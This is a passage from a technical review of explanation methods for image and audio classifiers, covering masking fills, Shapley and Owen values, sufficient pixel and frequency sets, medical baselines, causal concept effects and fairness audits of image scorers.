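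The next experiment filled only part of each spectrogram. A program divided it into 25 rectangular blocks, kept a random selection and filled the rest. The program redrew the boundaries 300 times and made 32 selections each time, producing 9,600 altered versions of each clip for each combination of fill and classifier.

To analyse the results, the researchers treated the 527 class scores as a point in a space with 527 dimensions. A straight line runs from the point for the completely filled clip to the point for the original. If d is the step from one end of this line to the other, and Δv is the step from the completely filled clip to a partly filled one, then

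τ = (Δv · d) / ‖d‖² and off-axis distance = ‖Δv − τd‖.

The first quantity, τ, is how far the output has moved along the line, from 0 at the filled end to 1 at the original. The second is the output's distance from the line. Under the additive assumption behind methods such as LIME, restoring half of the clip should move the output about halfway along the line.

Depending on the fill, the off-axis distance averaged 41% to 53% of the total distance moved for AST and 67% to 77% across the two versions of PANNs. LIME and similar methods follow the score of a single class, so they do not measure this movement in the other scores.

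These percentages can exceed 50% even when most of the movement is along the line, because the two distances are the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. If the output moves 4 units along the line and 3 away from it, the total distance is 5 and the off-axis share is 60%. Some off-axis movement would occur even with a perfect fill. For example, if half of a recording of a dog and a piano contains only the bark, the scores for that half should move towards "dog" and away from "piano". The study does not separate such changes from the effect of the fill. Better evidence of a distortion is that much of the movement often followed the same direction across many clips, and that this direction was specific to the combination of classifier and fill.

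SpecAugment reduced the distortion only for zeros, the fill it uses. Under zeros, the typical variation in off-axis distance within a clip fell from 14.6 for the PANNs version without SpecAugment to 7.5 for the version with it. The variation under the mean and noise fills barely changed. However, the distortion that remained under zeros was harder to correct, because its main direction changed more with the amount of masking. Without SpecAugment, 32% of the variation under zeros lay along a single direction, which stayed nearly the same however much of the clip the program kept.

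The explanation method also affects how much off-axis movement matters. In PANNs, this movement peaked when about half of the clip was filled. RISE, which averages a network's output over random masks, gives every mask full weight. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, gives half-filled clips the least weight and so is less affected. LIME gives more weight to lightly masked clips, which suits AST because AST's off-axis movement generally fell as more of the original remained.

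### Is a deleted frequency neutral?

Earlier in 2026, one of the researchers behind the audio study had described sound as easier to remove cleanly than pixels. In *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, Kelly and Chockler (2026) look for the smallest set of frequencies that preserves a classifier's answer. They argue that removing elements gives audio a natural neutral value, which lowers the risk of producing recordings unlike the training data. Liu and colleagues make the same argument about the waves in an image.

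Kelly and Chockler delete a frequency from the whole recording and leave everything else in place. The audio fill study instead replaced blocks that were limited in both time and frequency, which can cut a sound off abruptly. Its results therefore don't refute the claim about whole frequencies.

Deleting whole frequencies may still not be neutral. Deleting all of them leaves a recording of zeros, which two of the three classifiers in the fill study labelled "Silence". Deleting most of them can leave a very strange sound. When Kelly and Chockler combined several minimal sets of frequencies from music clips, the result did not sound like music, although the classifiers still recognised the genre. They also found that altering a single well-chosen frequency out of about 240,000 changed the classification of 58% of clips. A mathematically clean change can thus have a large effect on the output,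 and the off-axis test would be a good way to measure how much of that effect comes from unfamiliar input.

### Should the replacement fit what remains?

A more basic disagreement is whether replacement values should fit the inputs that stay. An analyst can draw the values independently of those inputs or conditionally, so that they fit. Independent draws can produce impossible records. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of someone who has never married but whose relationship status is "husband".

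The choice of replacement affects the result in an example from Janzing and colleagues, where two inputs are always equal and both are 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose both inputs are 1 and the output is 1. The average output is 1/2, so the Shapley values divide the remaining 1/2 between the inputs. With conditional draws, keeping either input forces the other to be 1. Whichever input comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/4 on average. The table compares these values with those from independent draws for three functions that give identical outputs on all the real data.

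| Function | Independent draws (first, second) | Conditional draws (first, second) |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the first input | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Returns the second input | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Returns the first input, but gives 5 for the impossible pair (1, 0) | 3/2, −1 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Janzing and colleagues would point to the first row, where only independent draws give no credit to the input that the function ignores. They treat the inputs as causes of the output, and setting one input in a computer does not change the others.

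Frye and colleagues worry about pairs of functions like those in the first two rows. If the first input is a person's sex and the second is a perfect stand-in for it, both functions treat every real person identically. A company could switch from one to the other and reduce the measured influence of sex to zero without changing a single decision. Frye and colleagues did something close to this with a network that predicts income from census data. They adjusted it to penalise dependence on the sex field, and 98.5% of its predictions stayed the same. Independent draws gave sex a value of zero in the adjusted network, while conditional draws gave similar values for the original and adjusted networks.

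Both results are accurate, but they measure different things. The zero shows how the adjusted network uses the sex field, but not whether its decisions still vary with sex through other fields, which an auditor looking for discrimination would want to know. Sarpong and Commey likewise recommend independent draws for finding faults in a model and conditional draws for measuring how well an input predicts the output in the observed data.

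The third row shows a practical danger of using independent draws with deep networks, which can behave erratically on impossible inputs. Frye and colleagues measured this with artificial data in which 20 readings normally agree. In the outliers, the first five readings disagree with the other 15, so a correct explanation should rank those five highest. The detector found every outlier, but independent draws produced the wrong top five for a quarter of them when the readings had little noise, and for two thirds when they had the most. Conditional draws made far fewer mistakes. The independent draws had mixed readings from different records, which created new outliers.

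Conditional draws are harder to produce because they require learning which values go together. Frye and colleagues offer two ways to do this. One trains a generative model to fill in the missing inputs. The other trains a second model to predict the original network's output directly from incomplete inputs, which is more stable but less flexible. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used software draw independently by default. People may also find independent draws easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a version that draws every missing input separately, although it produces even more unrealistic combinations.

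Inpainting a photograph replaces the removed region with a sample conditioned on the rest of the picture. In the husky example, this puts the snow back, because the rest of the picture implies snow. To find out whether a network uses the snow, an analyst needs a fill that doesn't depend on the surroundings. The analyst should try several such fills, since an effect that appears with only one colour or texture may come from the fill.

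### When the blank has to be a healthy patient

Some diseases show up in medical images as something missing. Doctors diagnose certain disorders of the oesophagus from the absence of a normal pressure wave, and a collapsed lung can appear on an X-ray as a missing lung boundary. In such images, a blank fill may look more like disease than like a healthy result.

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, show how this affects a method called Integrated Gradients. The method changes a blank image, or baseline, into the real one in small steps and calculates how quickly the class score responds to each pixel along the way. The score of pixel i is

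(xᵢ − bᵢ) × average rate of change,

where xᵢ is its real value and bᵢ its value in the baseline. If the pressure wave is missing, the real values there are close to 0. With a baseline of zeros, xᵢ − bᵢ is also close to 0, so the pixels that show the disease get almost no credit however strongly the network responds to them.

Geiger and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a medical baseline. The network should detect almost no evidence of the disease in it, it should be a plausible medical image, and it should closely resemble the patient's own image. A healthy version of the same patient's image meets all three. They generated such versions in two ways. One method compressed the image into a short code, adjusted the code until the classifier's output moved towards "healthy", and turned the code back into an image. The other used a diffusion model to add noise to the image and then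 remove it while steering the result towards a healthy image.

They measured the share of the total score in the resulting maps that fell outside the outlines of the diseased area. The last column uses whichever generator did better.

| Images | Zeros | A random healthy patient | Healthy version of the same patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure recordings | 85% | 83% | 72% |
| Chest X-rays | 92% | 94% | 85% |
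| Brain scans | 65% | 75% | 60% |

An image of a random healthy patient was a poor baseline, because two people's anatomy differs in many ways unrelated to the disease. Even with the best baseline, most of the score fell outside the area doctors had outlined. Some of that score may be correct, because a network can use evidence that doctors did not mark.

Part of the improvement also comes from the generator itself, because a good one changes little outside the diseased area, so xᵢ − bᵢ is small there regardless of the network. But this cannot explain all of the improvement. When Geiger and colleagues used only the difference between the two images as the map, without the network's rates of change, between 87% and 97% of the score fell outside the outline. A healthy baseline can also only explain why the network classified an image as diseased rather than healthy. To learn why it classified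 a tumour as one type rather than another, a doctor would need a baseline that shows the other type.

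## Combining many changes into one score

Testing regions one at a time can mislead in two ways. If several regions carry the same evidence, each seems unimportant, because the network can still use the others when one is covered. Regions that matter only in combination can seem too important, because covering any one of them removes the effect of them all.

An invented example shows both problems. A photograph of a dog is divided into five regions: ears, eyes, muzzle, legs and tail. The network adds 2 to its score for "dog" only if the ears, eyes and muzzle are all visible, and adds 1 only if the legs and tail are both visible. It answers "dog" whenever the score is at least 1. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbers for five players who produce goods together.

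The full picture scores 3. Covering the ears, the eyes or the muzzle lowers the score by 2, and covering the legs or the tail lowers it by 1. These drops add up to 8, more than the full score, because the same 2 points count three times. If the analyst records the answer instead of the score, covering any one region has no effect, since the network still outputs "dog". Revealing one region of a fully covered picture doesn't help either, because no region raises the score alone.

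### Averaging over random maskings

The early remedy was to cover many random combinations of regions, as LIME does. The formula that it fits to the results is

score ≈ a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + bₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is covered, and bᵢ is the region's importance score. The program chooses a and the scores to minimise the squared error, weighted so that some maskings count more than others. KernelSHAP (2017) uses the same procedure with weights that make each bᵢ an estimate of the Shapley value. RISE (2018) fits no formula and needs no segmentation. It gives each pixel the average score over the random maskings that left it visible.

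Suppose each region of the dog is visible half the time. When the ears are visible, the eyes and muzzle are both visible a quarter of the time, and so are the legs and tail. The average score is therefore 2/4 + 1/4 = 0.75. When the legs are visible, the whole head is visible an eighth of the time and the tail half the time, so the average is 2/8 + 1/2, which is also 0.75. RISE would give all five regions the same importance. LIME's formula would too if every masking had equal weight, with bᵢ = 0.5 for each region.

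The weights on the altered pictures break the tie. LIME gives more weight to lightly covered pictures, which pulls its numbers towards the one-at-a-time drops and puts the head first. KernelSHAP gives 2/3 to each part of the head and 1/2 to the legs and to the tail. Two programs can therefore run the network on the same altered pictures and rank the regions differently.

### Sharing credit down a tree

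Computing an exact Shapley value requires testing every combination of regions. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, reduces the work by arranging the regions in groups. While the analyst tests a region within its own group, every other group must be either entirely visible or entirely covered. *ShapBPT* gives an example with six regions in the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. The Owen value of region 1 averages its effect over 8 combinations of the other regions, whereas the Shapley value averages it over all 32.

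Groups can contain smaller groups, which makes a tree. If every group T splits into two parts, T₁ and T₂, the value of a unit i in T₁ is

Ω(i; Q, T) = ½ Ω(i; Q with T₂, T₁) + ½ Ω(i; Q, T₁).

Here Q is whatever is already visible outside T. The program computes the unit's value once with the neighbouring part visible and once with it covered, then averages the two. At the bottom of the tree, it reveals the last undivided group, measures the change in the score and divides that change equally among the group's pixels.

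Suppose the tree for the dog first separates the head from the legs and tail, then separates the ears from the eyes and muzzle. The ears add 2 half the time, when the eyes and muzzle are already visible, and nothing otherwise, so their value is 1. The eyes and muzzle split the remaining 1 equally, getting 1/2 each. If the tree had separated the muzzle first, the muzzle would have received 1 and the ears 1/2. All three parts affect the network's output in the same way, so this difference comes entirely from the tree.

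In return, the method needs far fewer evaluations. Fifty units have 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion. For a tree with two halves, five groups in each half and five units in each group, *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* gives a figure of 2² × 2⁵ × 2⁵ = 4,096 evaluations. A direct count differs somewhat. It gives 1,024 maskings for one unit, because the other half of the picture has 2 possible states, the four other groups in the same half have 16, and the five units in the group have 32. Computing the values of all 50 units takes 9,724 different maskings.

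### Fixed grids and trees that follow the picture

A tree that goes all the way down to single pixels still takes too many runs of the network. The number of runs for a balanced tree with d levels of splits grows as 4^d, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels needs about 16 levels, or some 4 billion runs. Programs therefore repeatedly split the region with the highest total value and stop after a set number of runs, such as 1,000. Because of this limit, the tree should reach the relevant region in as few splits as possible.

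The SHAP software halves each rectangle along its longer side, whatever the picture shows. An object that lies across a cut then takes many further splits to isolate. *ShapBPT* builds its tree from the bottom up instead. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions for which

(colour range)² × area × √perimeter

is smallest, measured on the region the merger would create. The top of the tree then tends to follow visible boundaries. Unlike LIME's superpixels, the regions are not final, because the program can keep splitting wherever the score is high.

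The tree in *O-Shap* also depends on the network. The program finds initial segments with an edge detector, runs the network on each segment alone and merges neighbours that receive similar scores. This is meant to keep the levels consistent, so that if the network recognises a dog in a small segment, it also recognises one in the larger segment that contains it.

Both papers, published in 2026, report better results than with fixed grids. *ShapBPT* compared methods in seven experiments, covering classification, object detection, facial attributes and defects in hazelnuts. Its trees consistently did better than the grid, and with only 100 runs they outperformed most of the other methods. Twenty people each ranked four kinds of map for four pictures. They put *ShapBPT* first in 51% of cases, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the grid in 6%.

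On 50 classes of ImageNet pictures, the maps from *O-Shap* overlapped the outlined objects by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.28 for SHAP and 0.22 for a method with a fixed hierarchy. But on a test that used boxes around the objects, *O-Shap* scored 0.47 and SHAP scored 0.61. *O-Shap* took 2.5 seconds per picture, compared with 3.7 for SHAP and 0.5 for the fixed hierarchy. Neither paper compares its method with the other's.

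Overlap scores favour any tree that follows object edges, even if the network relied on something else. *ShapBPT* partly addresses this problem with an artificial model whose output is the share of the object's pixels in view, so the correct explanation is known. But this model also depends on the region that an edge-following tree finds most easily. The tree's advantage could be smaller for a network that relies on a background texture.

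### The smallest set that keeps the answer

An analyst can look for regions that are enough to produce the network's answer, instead of dividing a score among regions. Chockler and colleagues found their small sufficient sets with ReX, a tool based on actual causality, which is a theory about the causes of particular past events. A set of regions is sufficient if the network gives the same answer when shown only those regions, and removing any one of them would change that answer. A region's responsibility is 1 divided by the number of regions in the smallest sufficient set that contains it, or 0 if no sufficient set contains it.

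The dog picture has two sufficient sets. The legs and tail form one, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. The ears, eyes and muzzle form the other, so each has 1/3. The legs, tail and ears together don't count as another set, because the legs and tail are enough without the ears. The legs and tail now rank above the head, although the head adds twice as much to the score.

Checking all combinations is easy with five regions and impossible with thousands of pixels. ReX therefore approximates:

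1. It divides the picture at random into four rectangles.
2. It runs the network on every combination of rectangles, covers the rest, and assigns responsibility to the rectangles in combinations that keep the answer.
3. It divides those rectangles into four again. If two rectangles are needed together, it keeps one visible while it divides the other.
4. It stops when the pieces contain fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same responsibility.
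5. It repeats the procedure, normally 20 times, with new random rectangles and averages the results for each pixel.
6. It reveals the pixels in order of responsibility until the network gives its original answer. These pixels are the explanation.

The published pseudocode for step 2 differs from the definition. It finds the smallest number k of other regions that must be covered before the answer depends on a given region, and sets that region's responsibility to 1/(k + 1). In the dog picture, k is 1 for every region, so all five would tie at 1/2. Anyone comparing responsibilities should check which version the software computes.

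To compare ReX with other tools, Chockler and colleagues applied step 6 to every tool's ranking. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the resulting sets covered 3.3% of the picture for ReX, 6.5% for LIME, 10.3% for RISE and 66.9% for KernelSHAP. The other tools were not designed to find small sets, so the comparison favors ReX. With the transformer ViT-B/32, ReX's sets averaged 16.9% of the picture, well above the 3% to 5% that the paper gives as typical. Revealing pixels in LIME's order also raised that network's confidence faster than revealing them in ReX's order.

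### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

A sufficient set can leave plenty of evidence behind. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, therefore define further kinds of set:

- A necessary set changes the answer when the analyst covers it and leaves everything else visible. For the dog, one part of the head plus either the legs or the tail is necessary.
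- A set can be both sufficient and necessary. The legs, tail and ears keep the answer "dog" when shown alone, and covering them removes it.
- A complete set is sufficient and necessary and also gives the network the same confidence as the full picture. For the dog, that takes all five regions.

Some papers call a set "necessary" or "complete" when it is both sufficient and necessary, so the definition matters more than the label.

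These sets can differ greatly in size and in the confidence they produce. ResNet-50 labelled one photograph "wash basin" with a confidence of 0.60. A tiny sufficient set gave the same label with a confidence of 0.04. A set that was both sufficient and necessary raised the confidence to 0.76, and covering it changed the label to "toilet seat". The set that brought the confidence back down to 0.60 contained 82% of the picture. The added pixels lowered the confidence, even though the network labelled them "wash basin" when given them alone.

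Sufficiency also holds only for the particular fill and for exactly those pixels. In a photograph of a ladybug, adding at most 20 more of the original pixels to a sufficient set changed the answer from "ladybug" to "eft", a young newt, although the full picture was still classified as "ladybug". Such changes are also a problem for *O-Shap*, because the proof that its trees are consistent assumes that a merged region scores about the average of its parts.

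Finding only one of an image's sufficient sets may also hide a fault in the network. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* describes a photograph that ResNet-50 labelled "racket". Two sufficient sets included part of the racket. A third was a piece of the tennis player's shorts, with slightly higher confidence (0.25) than the other two (0.23). An analyst who stopped after the first set would have concluded that the network had recognised the racket.

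### Sufficient frequencies in music

FreqReX, which Kelly and Chockler used in the search for small sets of frequencies they published in January 2026, applies the same definitions to sound. To guard against the ladybug problem, it accepts a set only if the label stays the same as it adds several more frequencies. It also requires the confidence to be at least half the original.

They tested five classifiers on clips from ten musical genres. The average size of a sufficient set ranged from 0.1% of the frequencies, for classical music on one classifier, to 41%, for disco on another. They then changed the strength of the sufficient frequencies one after another, in order of responsibility, until the label changed or they had altered 1,000 frequencies.

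The paper's headline figure of 58% for altering one of about 240,000 frequencies comes from the most easily changed of the five classifiers. The figures for the other four ranged from 18% to 48%. These percentages appear to be shares of successful attempts, not of all clips. For one classifier, the figure is 69% for up to five frequencies but only 55% for up to 1,000, which would be impossible if both were shares of all clips. If the 58% is a share of successful attempts, one frequency was enough for about 46% of all clips on the most easily changed classifier, because only 79% of its labels changed at all.

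Even the lower figure means that a label can depend on a minute part of the input, though not that the classifier relied on that part to recognise the genre. Changing the strength of a frequency can add something new to the recording, and a classifier that uses rhythm or harmony in ordinary music might still fail on the altered version. Many of the changes are also so small that rounding removes them when the sound is saved as an ordinary audio file. An analyst can check whether the responsibility ranking matters by making the same changes to randomly chosen frequencies.

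The unmusical combinations of sufficient sets give better evidence about what the classifiers treat as music. When Kelly and Chockler added together the sets from all 99 classical clips that had been labelled correctly, three of the five classifiers labelled the result "classical". Kelly and Chockler conclude that none of the systems appears to use relevant musical knowledge. Another possibility is that "classical" is a default label for strange sounds. One of the three classifiers also tended to give that label to what remained of other clips after FreqReX removed the sufficient and necessary frequencies.

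Neither experiment identifies evidence that a person could name. A set of frequencies may include parts of a bass line, a singer's voice and background hiss, and the method cannot separate them.

### Do sufficient sets work on other models?

If several classifiers recognised a genre by the same features, a sufficient set from one should usually work on the others. Kelly and Chockler (2026) tested this with 13 models in *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me*. For music, another classifier gave a sufficient set the same label only about 26% of the time, although all five classifiers were between 82% and 91% accurate on complete clips. Sets that were both sufficient and necessary got the same label about 42% of the time. For emotions in speech, sufficient sets got the same label from other models 11% to 25% of the time on average, depending on which model they came from.

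The rates for detecting fake speech were higher, between 30% and 83% on one collection. However, this task has only two possible answers, so two detectors could agree half the time by chance, compared with about 10% for random guesses among ten genres. All three detectors also labelled near-silence "real", so a set could seem to transfer even when little of the voice remained.

A low rate may mean that the models use different evidence, or that they react differently to recordings with most of their frequencies missing. The second explanation is possible because all of FreqReX's altered recordings are out of distribution, as Kelly and Chockler accept in this paper. Either way, a sufficient set describes one model and should not be presented as the essence of a genre or a voice.

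Image networks differ in a similar way. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, ran ReX on 15 networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The average sufficient set covered between 5% and 25% of the picture, depending on the network. They also compared the most accurate network from each of five families on pictures that all five labelled correctly. The overlap between two networks' sets averaged 0.14 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Low overlap doesn't prove that two networks need different evidence, because each picture may have several sufficient sets and ReX may have found a different one for each network. Showing each network the other's set would be a more direct test.

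### When the scores disagree

| Score | Each part of the head | Legs and tail, each | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop when covered alone | 2 | 1 | How far does the score fall if only this region disappears? |
| RISE | 0.75 | 0.75 | What is the average score when this region is visible and the others appear at random? |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/2 | What is this region's share of the full score? |
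| Owen value | 1 for the ears, 1/2 for the eyes and muzzle | 1/2 | What is its share, given this tree? |
| Responsibility | 1/3 | 1/2 | How small a set containing this region is enough for the answer? |

The Shapley value and responsibility rank the dog's regions in opposite orders because the Shapley value depends on how much the regions add to the score, while responsibility depends only on whether they are enough to produce the answer. The two are likely to disagree whenever a large group of regions adds a lot to the score and a small group adds just enough to produce the answer. A region that belongs to many sufficient sets tends to have a high Shapley value, but its responsibility depends only on the smallest of those sets. A region that lowers the score can have a negative Shapley value, whereas responsibility is never negative.

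A sufficient set is the more direct way to explain a decision about one picture, such as whether a network could have recognised a dog without seeing its face. The Shapley value is more suitable for measuring how much the face raised the score. The Owen value makes that measurement feasible with many regions, but it is worth checking whether a second tree gives the same ranking.

If there is room to show a user only three regions, choosing those with the highest Shapley values selects the ears, eyes and muzzle and omits the legs and tail, which also mattered. Czarnecki and colleagues consider this unfair to the smaller group. Each time their method selects a member of a group, it lowers the priority of the group's remaining members, so it would choose two parts of the head and either the legs or the tail. This represents both groups, but an image containing only those three regions would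 score 0, and the network would no longer answer "dog".

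## Changing a named attribute by editing the image or voice

Scores for regions or frequencies rarely show whether a network relies on an attribute such as a person's age or sex, because the attribute is spread over pixels that also carry other information. A counterfactual edit tests this directly. It is a realistic version of an input in which the editor tries to change only one named attribute.

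*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* describes a network that labels photographs of celebrities as women or men. The researchers trained it on photographs chosen so that 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. The network gave one photograph of a person with glasses a probability of 0.88 for "woman" and a generated copy without glasses 0.40, so the glasses had added 0.48. For a second network, trained on photographs in which 60% of the women and 40% of the men wore glasses, removing the glasses from another photograph lowered the probability only from 0.94 to 0.92.

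### The Causal Concept Effect

Averaging such differences over many images gives the Causal Concept Effect, which Goyal and colleagues define as

CaCE(C, f) = E[ f(I) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(I) | do(C = 0) ].

Here C is a concept that is either present (1) or absent (0), I is an image, f(I) is the classifier's output, and E is an average. The word "do" means that someone sets the concept rather than selecting images that already have it.

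The definition builds on the causal chain from concepts to image to output. Some concepts tend to occur together, as cars and bicycles do in street scenes. A process g turns concepts and chance details into an image, and the concepts can affect the output only through that image. An analyst can run the classifier at will, but nobody has fully described how real scenes produce photographs.

Setting C overrides whatever normally determines it and leaves every other concept unchanged. Goyal and his co-authors call this an important assumption and note that it can fail when concepts exclude each other, as when an editor adds "night" to a street scene and can't keep "day". The effect also depends on the process g, so pasting the same cut-out car into every street may give a different result from photographing streets with and without cars.

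### Why correlation is not enough

Without "do", the formula compares images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a case where this comparison is misleading. A model responds only to an animal's colour, and 90% of the cats in the data are white while 90% of the dogs are black. If the model outputs 1 for white and 0 for black, its average output is 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for dogs, a difference of 0.8. Turning every cat into a dog of the same colour would not change the model's output, so the causal effect of "cat" is 0.

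The same problem affects TCAV, a widely used score. TCAV finds the direction in which a network's activations differ between images with and without a concept. The score is the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's output for that class. In the example, the directions for "cat" and "white" may be nearly the same, so "cat" could get a high TCAV score.

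Goyal et al. tested this with images they could control completely. In one set, a network distinguished horizontal bars from vertical ones, and each bar was red or green. In another, a network distinguished bathrooms from showers, and some pictures had an object pasted in. They could recolour a bar or leave out the object, so they knew the true effect.

| Concept and how often it occurred in each class | True effect | Estimate from generated pairs | Difference without "do" | TCAV |
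|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red: 60% of horizontal bars, 40% of vertical | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red: 99% of horizontal bars, 1% of vertical | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Object: 60% of bathrooms, 40% of showers | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Object: 99% of bathrooms, 1% of showers | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

TCAV counts how many images the network would respond to, not how strongly, so its scores are not on the same scale as the other columns. Even so, a score of 0.76 would lead most readers to think that colour mattered to the network, when the network ignored it.

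### Generating the other version

Outside such controlled sets, the analyst needs a generative model to make the edits. Goyal and his co-authors used a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from that code. They also gave it labels for the class and the concept. They calculated the estimates in the table by drawing random codes, generating two images with different concept labels from each code, and averaging the differences in the classifier's output.

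Explaining a network's answer to a particular picture requires starting from the code of a real photograph, but this was less accurate on some datasets. For the bars with the strongest link between colour and direction, it gave 0.30 instead of 0.58.

A generator can learn the same correlations that the analyst is trying to remove. One trained on street scenes might add a car whenever it receives the label "bicycle". Two tests can reveal a bad generator. Switching the class, such as the digit in a picture of a handwritten number, should have a large effect, while switching a dummy label assigned by coin toss should have almost none. On coloured digits, switching the class had an effect of 0.152, where the maximum was about 0.2, and switching the dummy label had an effect of 0.003. Goyal et al. point out that passing both tests doesn't prove that an estimate is right.

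Newer generators make sharper pictures but can still change several attributes at once. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) shows edits that change a person's eyebrows along with their hair colour. In the celebrity photographs it uses, blond people often wear heavy make-up and are seldom male. The paper's own method describes an image as a sum of separate components, reverses one of them and generates a new picture. It makes about 64 edits a second, while several older methods take 50 seconds for each edit. In a test with artificial squares, however, only 17.5% of its edits changed a network's answer through a real change in content, compared with 36% for the best of the slower methods.

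In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object to using generators because they explain one black box with another. If an edited scan changes the diagnosis, the change may reflect what the generator learned about tumours. Their method starts with a scan that the classifier labels healthy and finds the most similar scan that it labels diseased. ReX, the tool for finding small sufficient sets, has already identified the pixels behind the diseased label. The method then shifts the pixels in a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels until the classifier's label changes.

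This shows how small a change to an image can alter a diagnosis, but the altered patch may not look like disease or anything else a doctor could name. The method therefore can't replace a generator for measuring the effect of a named attribute.

### OCCAM: naming, finding and erasing

Erasing an object is easier than changing an attribute such as age, and software can now do it without a fixed list of objects. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, combine existing models into a procedure that needs only the classifier's output scores:

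1. Gemma 3, a language model that accepts images, lists what it finds in a picture, such as "eye", "beak", "feathers" and "macaw".
2. SAM 3, a version of Segment Anything that responds to text, outlines each item. The program discards any item that SAM 3 cannot outline.
3. LaMa, an inpainting model, erases one item at a time and fills the gap to match its surroundings.
4. The classifier runs on each edited picture. An item's score is s = f(x) − f(x̃), the confidence in the original answer before the edit minus the confidence after it.
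5. The program stores the scores from all pictures in a database, which a language model can query to write a report on how the classifier recognises a class.

Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, which finds concepts from a network's activations, on 15,380 photographs. OCCAM found at least one usable concept in 99.6% of them, and CE-FAM in 82.0%. With ResNet-50, erasing a concept OCCAM found lowered confidence by 47% on average, compared with 44% for CE-FAM. Erasing the most influential concept in each photograph lowered it by 94% on average, compared with 84% for CE-FAM. These averages count any rise in confidence as zero and do not adjust for the size of the erased area.

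Overlapping concepts are a more serious problem. In a report on the class "macaw", the drops were large for "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" and "plumage", and very small for "beak" and "eye". The report suggested that the classifier did not rely mainly on the beak and eye. But four of the five leading concepts are names for the whole bird, and erasing the bird also erases its beak and eyes, which violates the assumption that one concept changes while the others stay fixed. The beak and eye may also have low scores because OCCAM erases each item separately, leaving the rest of the bird visible, and the remaining features may be redundant with the erased one. Erasing the beak and eyes together would be a better test.

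Flaws in the inpainting can also affect the classifier's confidence. Russo and colleagues compared the original and edited photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is low when two collections of pictures have similar statistics. The distance was 0.76, and they conclude that confidence drops because the objects are missing, not because the edits are flawed. But a comparison of whole collections gives little evidence of how a classifier reacts to a smudge in one picture. Erasing a patch of the same size elsewhere in the picture would test directly whether the editing itself lowers confidence. Inpainting can also put back what was erased, as it does with the snow in the husky example.

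Some concepts, such as "night" or "blurred", have no location in an image. OCCAM leaves these out if the segmentation model finds nothing to outline. If it does outline something, the label can be misleading. For the class "volleyball", one of the most influential concepts for the model SigLIP was "youth". An image editor can't erase youth and leave the player, so the score probably measures the effect of erasing a young person.

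### Four image scorers and skin lightness

Audits of protected attributes need an edit that changes the attribute but keeps the person in the picture. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) examined LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, four models that score how good a picture looks or how much people would like it. Developers use such scores to choose training pictures for image generators and to pick the best of several generated pictures, so a scorer that favoured light or dark skin could affect who appears in the results.

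Xu changed only the lightness of the skin. A program found the skin in each picture and shifted its lightness by 5, 10 or 15 units in either direction on a standard 100-point scale, blending the edges. Every other pixel stayed the same. With the original, this made seven versions of each picture. Xu did this with 210 photographs of real faces and 54 pictures from the image generator SDXL, and calculated

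Δ(shift) = score(shifted picture) − score(original).

If a scorer gives higher scores to darker skin, Δ should be positive for darker versions and negative for lighter ones, whereas if any alteration lowers the score, Δ should be negative for both. For each scorer, Xu therefore reports a fidelity index, which is positive when alterations in both directions lower the score, and an asymmetry, which is negative when darker versions score higher than lighter ones.

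| LAION-Aesthetics | 54 generated pictures | 210 real faces |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity index | −0.005 (not significant) | +0.074 |
| Asymmetry | −0.211 | +0.032 |
| Shift in skin tone when picking the best of four | −26.1° | +0.2° (not significant) |

On the generated pictures, LAION-Aesthetics appeared to favour darker skin strongly. On the real faces, the asymmetry was much smaller and in the opposite direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.059. The unaltered photograph usually scored highest. The last row shows the difference in skin tone between the highest-scoring picture out of four and a random pick, in degrees on a scale that dermatologists use. Negative values mean darker skin.

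The other scorers did not all follow this pattern. PickScore's results were weaker on real faces but kept the same direction. HPSv2's asymmetry also changed sign, but it was below 0.003 in both cases. Such a small difference in scores can still visibly affect which pictures are chosen. Picking the best of four by HPSv2's scores shifted skin tone by 14.3° towards darker skin among generated pictures and by 4.3° towards lighter skin among real ones.

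Xu attributes the result on generated pictures to differences in composition and lighting when SDXL draws people with different skin tones. This can explain why comparisons between different pictures mislead, but not why darkening the skin within a single generated picture raised its score, since the composition stayed the same. LAION-Aesthetics may respond differently to darkening a generated face than to darkening a photograph. Whatever the cause, the result from generated faces would have been a poor guide to real ones.

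### Placebo edits

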